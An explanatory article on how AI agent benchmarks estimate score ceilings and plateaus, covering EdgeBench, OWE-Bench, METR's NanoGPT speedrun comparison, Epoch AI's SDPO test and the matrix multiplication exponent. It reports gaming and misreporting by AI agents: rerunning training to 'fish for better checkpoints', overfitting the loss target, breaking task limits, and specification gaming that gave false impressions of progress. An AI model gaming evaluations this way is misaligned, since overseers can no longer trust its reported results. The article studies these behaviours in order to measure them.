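Andon Labs worked out by hand what a good player could earn in one simulated business. Two benchmarks from 2026 estimate score ceilings for dozens of tasks, each of which can occupy an agent for hours or days. EdgeBench, from the research team ByteDance Seed, fits a curve to the agents' scores and uses the level at which it should flatten as the ceiling. OWE-Bench, from the company Mercor, estimates a ceiling for each task in advance.

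### A curve for the average

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 134 tasks, including rewriting the program git in another language, routing delivery vehicles, completing machine-checked proofs and writing a program that plays NetHack. An agent can run its own tests any number of times and submit versions of its work to a separate judge, which scores them on hidden cases and returns feedback. Each model made three 12-hour runs per task. Some longer runs of 28 and 72 hours brought the total to about 38,000 hours.

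The researchers rescaled every task to run from 0 to 100. They took the best score each run had reached so far, averaged it over all the tasks, and fitted this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the number of hours worked, and S_max is the level that the average approaches as t grows. The denominator equals 2 when t = t_mid, so t_mid is the time the agent needs to get halfway to S_max. The larger the exponent β is, the more of the progress happens close to t_mid. The curve is called a log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

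For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.8 hours and β = 0.93. After two hours the formula gives 55 / (1 + 0.4^0.93), or about 38.6, and after 12 hours it gives 50.9. The measured averages were 39.0 and 51.3.

The fit is very close for all five models, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. This was not very hard to forecast, because the averages rose by only 2 to 4.5 points after the sixth hour. Best-so-far scores are also easier to fit because they can't go down.

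A straight line in log time fitted much worse than the log-sigmoid, with a typical error of 0.72 points against 0.39, so the averages were flattening. But three other S-shaped curves had errors of about 0.40, and Zhu and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the data which of the four is right. These curves approach their limits at different speeds, so each could put the final plateau at a different height.

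### Five models, five plateaus

The next table gives the fitted values for each model. The last column, calculated from the formula, is the time the model would need to reach 90% of its own S_max.

| Model | Score at 12 hours | S_max | t_mid | β | Time to 90% of S_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 h | 0.93 | 8.5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 h | 0.53 | 57 hours |
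| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 h | 0.49 | 4 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 h | 0.44 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 h | 0.93 | 10 hours |

All five models worked on the same tasks, so the environment ceiling was the same for all of them. S_max is therefore a forecast of where one agent will stall and not an estimate of the best attainable score. DeepSeek's curve levels off at 34. Opus had already averaged 39.0 after two hours, so DeepSeek's plateau is an agent limit. (The harness may explain some of the gap, since Opus could usually keep a million tokens in view and DeepSeek only 200,000.)

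GLM-5.1 has the second-lowest score and the highest S_max. Taken literally, its curve would overtake that of Opus after about 15 days of work on each task. The longest runs lasted three days, and GLM's data are too short to support such a prediction. Two very different curves both pass within 0.4 points of all six of its published averages between hours 2 and 12:

| Time | GLM-5.1, measured | Curve with S_max = 50 | Curve with S_max = 80 |
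|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 26.0 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 hours | 32.9 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| 12 hours | 37.4 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| 72 hours | | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Limit | | 50 | 80 |

(The first curve has t_mid = 1.8 hours and β = 0.57, and the second has t_mid = 17.2 hours and β = 0.34.) The two curves for the speedrun records had the same problem, since they nearly matched on the early records but had completely different floors. The figure for Opus is more certain because Opus had already reached 93% of its S_max by hour 12.

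Even so, 55 was not the limit for the agents of mid-2026. An agent that matched the best of the five on every task would have beaten all five. In a task about extending Vault, a tool for storing passwords and keys, Opus averaged 100 and no other model got above 29.1. In another, on the internal structure of a database server called PocketBase, Opus scored zero in every run while GPT-5.5 averaged 62.5.

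On some tasks the models had nothing left to gain. All five averaged 100 on a program for processing streams of data, although Zhu and colleagues had looked for tasks that no current agent could max out. Another task asks for a server that imitates the PostgreSQL database on top of a simpler one, with a score based on the share of PostgreSQL's own tests that the server passes. All five models finished between 7.7 and 8.2. Scores that close, from models made by four companies, suggest a ceiling, but PostgreSQL itself passes the tests, so someone would have to find out how many of the failed ones can be passed on the simpler database.

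Newer models also improved faster. On 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much in the first two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The newer models earned many points on those tasks that the older ones had missed.

### Stalls and jumps in single tasks

Few individual runs resemble the average. ByteDance Seed's website summary of *EdgeBench* (2026) shows one task on which agents improve steadily, one on which they improve quickly and then stall, and one on which they are stuck for hours before a sudden breakthrough.

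Zhu and colleagues trace one run in which GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, starting from the raw data of two detectors. The agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its score stalled at 52.3, and broad changes to its signal processing did not raise it. The judge's feedback then showed that the weakest important part was the motion of the two black holes, which carries 30% of the marks. Between hours 4 and 5 the agent raised its score on that part from 64.2 to 89.0, which added 7.4 points to the total. Later it improved one detector's waveform from about 47 to 95, which added another 7 points, and it finished at 67.0.

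From the total score alone, the plateau at 52.3 could have looked like the agent's limit. The breakdown by component also shows that two spectrograms, which plot signal strength at each frequency over time, account for more than 22 of the 33 points still missing at the end.

The average can rise smoothly even if no single task does. Suppose that every task's score jumps from 0 to 100 in a single moment, and that half of the tasks have jumped after one hour, three quarters after three hours and 90% after nine. The average then follows the log-sigmoid with t_mid = 1 and β = 1 exactly. At hour nine the curve is nearly flat, yet each remaining task could still gain 100 points, and the curve doesn't show whether any of them will.

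### Restarts and memory

A best-so-far score also rises through luck alone if an agent makes enough attempts. To separate luck from learning, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six two-hour attempts. It started from scratch on each attempt, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

The agent therefore gained something from its earlier work that it could not get from repeated attempts. Part of the difference may come from the length of the run, since a job that needs five hours can't be finished in any number of two-hour attempts.

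A larger context also raised Opus's scores. On 42 tasks, Opus scored 5.8 points more after two hours with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, and 4.4 points more after 12 hours, even though both versions could save notes in files. Both gains are larger than Opus's overall lead of 2.9 points over GPT-5.5, which ran with a context of 256,000 tokens. It is therefore plausible that the larger context put Opus first, but the two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, so they don't prove it.

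### A theory of the curve

Zhu and colleagues propose a reason for the shape. They treat a task's score as many small units, such as tests passed, and assume that each unit the agent has earned makes related ones easier to earn. A program that runs at all, for instance, lets the agent find the next bug. If x is the share of the reachable units it has earned so far, progress depends both on x, the work it can build on, and on 1 − x, what is left:

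dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The rate is 0.09β when x is 10%, rises to a peak of 0.25β at 50%, and falls back to 0.09β at 90%. Time enters as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so an agent working at a steady pace takes longer on each step than on the last. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid.

The derivation assumes that no task has a strong bottleneck that holds up everything behind it. It also assumes that the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, since otherwise their average would be some other S-shape. This second assumption looks doubtful for a collection in which some tasks are finished early and others make little progress for hours. Zhu and colleagues say that this is one mechanism that would produce the curve, and that the process can break down in these ways. Tasks that each jump once, as in the example,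 produce the same curve without any small units.

The most important assumption for headroom is that the set of reachable units stays fixed. The theory takes S_max as given, so it doesn't explain why Opus should stall at 55 rather than 90. If an agent keeps working and discovers an approach that opens up new units, S_max rises.

### OWE-Bench: five kinds of ceiling

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) instead state what a full score would mean for each of 26 engineering tasks. An agent has 4 to 18 hours for a task such as speeding up a database, designing an aircraft, training a small language model or locating a series of earthquakes. It can test its work on the cases provided, but it is scored on hidden ones.

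Every task has a baseline b, usually what the starting solution earns, and a ceiling c. A raw reward r becomes

max(0, min(1, (r − b) / (c − b))).

In the aircraft task, the starting design earns 0.227 and the ceiling is 1. A design that earns 0.6 therefore scores (0.6 − 0.227) / 0.773, or 48%. Anything below the baseline counts as 0% and anything above the ceiling as 100%.

The ceilings come from five kinds of evidence:

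| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example of a full score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | The trained model solves every hidden chess puzzle |
| Engineering bound | 6 | A GPU routine gets 95% of the way to the speed of one that only reads the data |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Concrete buildings 0.37% cheaper than the best known designs |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | A graphics library needs 6.64 times fewer instructions |
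| Target set by the authors | 2 | An aircraft earns the maximum of 100 points |

These six ceilings can't be too low, because nobody can do better than an exact answer, but they may be far too high. The chess task, for example, asks an agent to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed budget, and a full score requires that model to solve 1,000 puzzles in two separate tests. Perhaps no training method could get a model of that size to do so.

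An engineering bound is most convincing when it rests on a measurement. For example, a routine that reads data and calculates with it can hardly run faster than the measured speed of one that only reads it. Other bounds depend on a judgement, such as the assumption that a program for quantum chemistry could use 35% of the processor's peak speed. The scoring on five of these six tasks makes the remaining room look larger than it is. If p is the share of the gap to the bound that the agent has closed, the reward is ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln 20. Closing half of the gap therefore earns a score of only 23%, and an agent that scores 50% has closed about 78% of the gap.

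When the ceiling is the best known result plus a margin, most of the headroom is certainly real, because a person or program has already produced that result, but the margin is a guess. In one task, the agent reorders the functions in a program so that it touches less memory at startup. A full score requires closing 40% of the gap to ideal packing, and the best known order closes 35%, for a score of about 87.5%. Nobody has shown that the last 12.5 points are achievable, though an order even better than a full score requires might exist.

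The eight ceilings based on models or reference solutions vary a great deal. The graphics library's ceiling of 6.64 comes from a cost model that gives a range of 3.7 to 8.3. In a task about filling cloud gaps in satellite images, the designers trained the reference program on the hidden answers, so an agent without those answers probably can't match it.

The designers' targets are the weakest evidence of what is possible. The designers calibrated the aircraft task's maximum score by hand, against reference designs for each mission. But one of the 112 attempts at the task, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached that maximum, so the other 111 fell short of a score that an agent could reach.

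### How far the models got

Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 54.6% (95% interval: 46.2% to 63.0%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 41.2%.

If we count only Fable's best attempt at each task, its average rises to 68.3%. So, at least on these hidden cases, the same agent could earn nearly 14 of the 45 points it was missing under the same rules, though a little of that gain may be luck in the grading. Some of the distance to the ceilings is therefore unreliability, which an agent could reduce without any new skill.

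Cole and colleagues also ran six models with shorter time limits.

| Share of the full time limit | Fable 5.2 | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 14.3% | 21.1% | 9.5% | 17.7% | 3.3% |
| 1/8 | 22.1% | 27.6% | 14.4% | 26.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/4 | 34.1% | 32.3% | 21.4% | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| 1/2 | 43.5% | 38.6% | 31.6% | 37.2% | 9.2% |
| Full | 54.6% | 44.2% | 41.6% | 41.2% | 11.8% |

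The last doubling added about 11 points to Fable 5.2's score and 10 to Opus's, so neither had reached a plateau. It added 4 to Sol's. A test at an eighth of the limit would have ranked Astra first and Opus far behind Sol. The order depends on the budget, as it could in EdgeBench, where a model with a low t_mid leads early and one with a high S_max may catch up.

As in EdgeBench, long runs beat repeated short ones. On five tasks, Cole and colleagues let Opus and Sol work either once for the full time or twice for half of it. From each pair of short runs, they submitted the version that did better on the provided cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher, and it would still have scored 3.4 points higher if they had picked the short run with the better hidden score.

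### Two stalls with different causes

On the same five tasks, extending the time from half the limit to the full limit raised the two models' scores by about 10 points, but they still finished about 50 points below the ceilings. On two of the tasks, concrete buildings and the rearrangement of functions, the experimenters then gave the finished work to a new run of the same model for one more hour. The average gain was half a point, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0.

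By the usual definition this is a plateau, at least over an hour. The new run started without the old run's notes, so continuing the old run for another hour might have helped more. The ceilings suggest different causes on the two tasks. On the concrete buildings, Sol had averaged 54% and Opus 34%, while the best known designs would come close to 100%. Much better scores were therefore possible, and the agents weren't reaching them. However, the agents have to write a procedure for unseen buildings, which is harder than improving a building they can study.

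On the other task, Sol had averaged 82%, within six points of the best known order. Most of its remaining room for improvement was the margin that the designers had added. Opus had averaged 47%, so its stall was again a limit of the agent. The flat result from an extra hour therefore includes both a model that may have been close to the end of the task and one that clearly wasn't.

### Deadlines that change the score without running out

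A time limit can lower an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher, yet 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus typically stopped after little more than an hour.

The agent had twelve test flights under either time limit and used them all. With less time, it used them up sooner and then stopped, in some runs explaining that it could no longer check any changes. Raising the limit again, from eight hours to 16, added another 10.8 points. The experimenters could therefore raise the eight-hour score by changing a number in the instructions, even though Opus had stopped of its own accord and appeared to have finished. This is an unusual budget limit because the agent imposed most of it on itself.

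GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours whether its limit was eight hours or 16, and it earned nearly the same reward (0.153 and 0.149). Opus averaged 0.545 with eight hours on the same task, so GLM's plateau came from the agent.

The agents' own tests can also make a task look finished. In a task about detecting faults in machine bearings, every submission got a perfect score on the provided cases, while the average on hidden machines was 33%. An agent relying on the provided cases would have seen a hard cap and had no sign of which version to improve. Across 21 tasks, scores on provided cases were 18 points higher than on hidden ones. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the models guessed 21 points too high on average, so they often had a poor idea of how much room was left to improve.

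### Clipping and the choice of tasks

OWE-Bench counts everything above a ceiling as 100%, so its scores can't show that a ceiling was too low. A set of buildings 5% cheaper than the best known designs would get the same score as one 0.37% cheaper. Fable's successful aircraft may barely meet the requirement for the maximum score or far exceed it.

Clipping also stops a score above 100% on one task from hiding a failure on another, as happened in the uncapped Atari averages. An agent that would score 140% on one task and 20% on another averages 60% instead of 80%, and the remaining 40-point gap comes entirely from the second task. Clipping also means that a submission that makes the starting solution worse scores zero rather than below zero, which makes weak agents look better than they are.

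The choice of tasks probably has a larger effect. The designers tested tasks with Sol, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and rejected a task in its current form if a model's average over three attempts got two thirds of the way to the ceiling. Those models were therefore likely to end up at least 33 points below the ceiling on almost every remaining task. Their distance from 100% is partly a result of this selection, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't be generalized to other engineering work.

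The same check could also favour tasks whose ceilings are set too high. Suppose an agent earns 55 raw points on each of two tasks, where the baseline is zero and no agent could earn more than 60. If the designers of one task correctly estimate the ceiling at 60, the agent scores 92% and the task is excluded. If the designers of the other set it at 100, the agent scores 55% and the task is kept, although only five of its apparent 45 points of headroom exist. Three reviewers had to approve every task, which should have caught the worst errors, but a ceiling that is somewhat too high is hard to notice when nobody has come near it.

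The opposite mistake can become clear when new models reach ceilings that once looked remote. Fable 5.2, which the designers did not use for the check, already averages 62.2% on the eight software tasks. Some of those tasks would probably fail the two-thirds rule if the designers reapplied it today.

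## NanoGPT and other algorithm records: people and agents on the same problem

When an agent stalls on an OWE-Bench task, a person doesn't usually take over to see how much further they could get. The NanoGPT speedrun allows something close to that comparison, because people have been improving the same program in public since May 2024. Contributors compete to speed up the training of a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

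The program has to run on eight H100 GPUs, and the clock stops when the model's loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At 3.28, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contributors may change almost everything else, including the model's design and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). By April 2026, 82 successive records had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. AI agents are credited with four of the recent records.

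### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a comparison of how much people and agents improve on this problem with the same spending. It summarises each agent's performance as an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on budgets below that amount and less on budgets above it.

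Suppose people cut the training time by 1% for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent that spends x dollars cuts it by 1.5x / (x + 750) percent.

| Money spent | Gain by people | Gain by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| $750 | 0.30% | 0.75% |
| $3,000 | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 1.40% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000. However much this agent spends, it never gains more than 1.5%.

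Someone who could hire both would switch from the agent to people after spending about $930, well before $3,000, because each further dollar would then buy more improvement from people. At that point the agent has gained 0.83%, which would have cost about $2,070 in human labour, so using the agent first saves roughly $1,150. METR suggests this saving as a second measure of what an agent is worth.

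The horizon, the budget at which people catch up with the agent, exists only if the agent's returns shrink faster than people's.

### Six runs from record 78

To estimate what a 1% improvement costs when people make it, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussion. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, this gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 and describes as very rough.

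The cost of each 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The contributors told METR that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but their tools and intuitions had improved enough to make up for it.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Each run had a budget of $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 GPUs for experiments.

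Training times vary slightly between runs, so an agent that tries many useless changes will find some that appear to help. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best of 100 useless changes will look about 0.75% faster. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had real gains and horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% (1.3 seconds) and GPT-5.5 by about 1% (0.9 seconds).

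The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected several changes as too closely fitted to the target. For instance, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target.

### Why the plateau belongs to the agents

Up to record 78, each 1% gain had cost people about the same amount of money, while the agents levelled off after gaining about 1%. If there had been almost no room left to improve the program, people should have been stalling too. By July, the public record was also faster than the final versions by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which had known about the later improvements. Those improvements prove that the agents had stopped while better solutions were available, regardless of what an hour of human work costs.

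The steady human cost is much weaker evidence of where the floor is. At $2,500 for each 1% reduction, halving the time again would take 69 improvements and about $170,000. But METR observed the steady rate over only one halving, and video-game record curves give reason not to extrapolate from a stretch like that.

METR's estimate of human costs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One of the two contributors said he had also spent around 500 hours that year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. If his 18 records took 24 hours each, the average in the interviews, adding those hours would more than double his total. METR shows how the horizon changes with the assumed cost:

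| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons vary enormously, so $3,000 is not a reliable measure of how good these agents are. The flattening is much more robust. At the horizon, an agent's gain equals its spending divided by the human cost of 1%. GPT-5.5 had therefore gained about 0.92% after spending $2,300 and about 0.94% after $9,400. The additional $7,100 improved its result by only about 0.02%, whereas people would have gained about 0.7% with that money even at $10,000 per 1%. However, each model had only one run, and another run might have stalled later.

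A second possible explanation is an inefficient harness. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many more than they needed. But cheaper experiments would mostly let an agent reach the same plateau for less money. In the example with two curves, an agent that did the same work for half the money would gain 1.5x / (x + 375) percent, and its horizon would rise only from $3,000 to $3,375. To raise the plateau, a new harness would have to lead the model to different ideas. METR saw a slight sign of this when agents given more GPUs to use in parallel seemed to run slightly more ambitious experiments.

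The models may also have trained on the speedrun. In earlier runs that started from record 12, set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying known improvements from later records. METR discarded those runs as evidence, and found no sign that any model knew the records after number 78. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they use the speedrun in training. A model that had practised on it might improve quickly and then plateau, which would make its gains from the first few hundred dollars of spending look more impressive than they should. But such practice wouldn't explain why people could keep improving past the point where the model stopped.

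### Apple-picking

Record 78 already contained changes by AI agents, including record 72, so earlier agents may have already found the improvements best suited to the agents in METR's test. METR explains why this matters with its apple-picking model. Agents can find only some kinds of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They find the first improvements easily, but after that, extra time doesn't help. Adding a second, similar agent doesn't double the number of improvements either, because it can find only the same ones.

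To test whether a plateau comes from the environment or the agent, an experimenter could start the same agent from two equally fast programs, one improved by people and one by agents. In the apple-picking model, an agent's performance relative to people depends on how many improvements agents have already found, but not on how many people have. If few improvements remain, the agent should find little from either starting point. If it gained much more from the program improved by people, the limit would be in what agents can find. The test is difficult to set up because the programs no agent has touched are older records, which models have read about in training.

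The agents' attempts fit the model fairly well. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings, whereas people often change the neural network's design or how the system runs. But GPT-5.5 also timed the steps of a training run and used the results to rewrite the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which was the maintainer's favourite change. Evidently, the set of branches that agents can reach is not fixed.

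RE-Bench, METR's earlier set of research engineering tasks, showed the same crossing of curves in 2024. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now two years old, so their limits are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

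GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are no longer the strongest models either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are also becoming harder to measure on this kind of work. In a similar contest, to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing solution. Claude Fable 5 set a new best, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. A stronger model would be expected to do this if the earlier models had stalled because of their own limits. Specification gaming means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose, so a new best time in such a contest needs the same scrutiny as the changes that NanoGPT's maintainer rejected.

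The expenditure horizon also leaves out people and agents working together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A model that stalls when it works alone may still be useful to someone who can supply the next idea. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of either result came from the people.

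### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI measured headroom without estimating what human labour costs. It chose a training method that people had recently invented, made sure the agents had never seen it, and asked them to find one as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model further by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

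On a scale where the existing method scores 0% and SDPO scores 100%, Sol's best attempt scored 35% on a generous reading, but it made training considerably slower. At similar training times, and without the parts that broke the task's limits, it scored 15%, apparently because Sol copied techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

SDPO scored 85 points higher than Sol on this scale, so at least that much headroom remained. There may be more, because a method better than SDPO may exist. The 15% is less useful for comparing Sol with human researchers, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most researchers who set out to invent one would probably not match it either.

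Sol and Fable 5 both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Without Owen and Bye's checks, a reader might have concluded that both agents were still making progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had given the same false impression of progress on NanoGPT.

Newer models were probably trained on data that included the SDPO paper, so their results helped test whether agents had only been missing the idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when given the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out the method, not just thinking of it. Some of the shortfall could come from details that the paper leaves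 out, which a human team would also have to work out to reproduce the result.

### Matrix multiplication: from 2.37 to 9/4

On NanoGPT and in Epoch AI's test, people had gone further than the agents. In matrix multiplication, however, people had been stuck, and AI made further progress, then proved how far that progress could go.

In this problem, a matrix is a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The ordinary way to multiply two of them takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and showed how to get the product with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this inside each block takes about n^2.81 operations in all, because doubling n multiplies the work by seven. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below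 2, because any method has to write down the n² entries of the product.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best known by 2024 | 5.17 times |
| 2.258 | OpenAI, September 2026 | 4.78 times |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 4.76 times |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 4 times |

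The record upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent had barely moved for years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered it from 2.37287 to 2.37286 by refining the laser method, the technique behind decades of records. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the technique had reached its limit. A curve fitted to the recent records would have levelled off near 2.37.

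Most people in the field did not believe that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was exactly 2. He doubted them because he knew of no strong argument for it. The best proofs showed only that an algorithm needs at least a few times n² multiplications, for example 2.5n², which does not rule out an exponent of 2.

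OpenAI's September result lowered the record more than 10,000 times as far as the step from 2.37287 to 2.37286 did. It used a different starting point, polynomial multiplication. The October proof lowered the exponent to 9/4. It showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not give one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then supplied an explicit algorithm.

At that point 9/4 could have been another plateau. Several groups had confirmed it, but they were all building on the same idea, so their agreement was not evidence about whether a different idea could do better. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give less than 9/4. This is a limit on a method, as the end of the laser method was, and researchers could still hope to get around it with a new ingredient.

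The lower bound that OpenAI published on 24 November removed that hope. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the items in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate proof shows is possible, so no such algorithm can exist. OpenAI wrote the proof of the exponent in the proof-checking language Lean, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild passed two separate checkers.

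Now that we know the true exponent, we can calculate that the 2024 record left about 0.12 of room for improvement. The record table had suggested almost no room, and the popular guess of 2 had suggested 0.37, about three times too much. The experts were right that they had stalled before the problem ran out, but wrong about how much improvement remained. They needed the lower bound to know where to stop looking because, like the solution of checkers, it covers every possible strategy. They could not have worked this out from the long stall at 2.37 or the sudden fall to 2.25.

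The new theorem fixes the exponent, which describes how the work grows for very large matrices, but leaves a wide range of possible counts at any particular size. Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications to multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices. The theorem guarantees only that no algorithm can do it with fewer than about 3 million multiplications and divisions. The best possible count for that size is unknown, but it lies between those two numbers.
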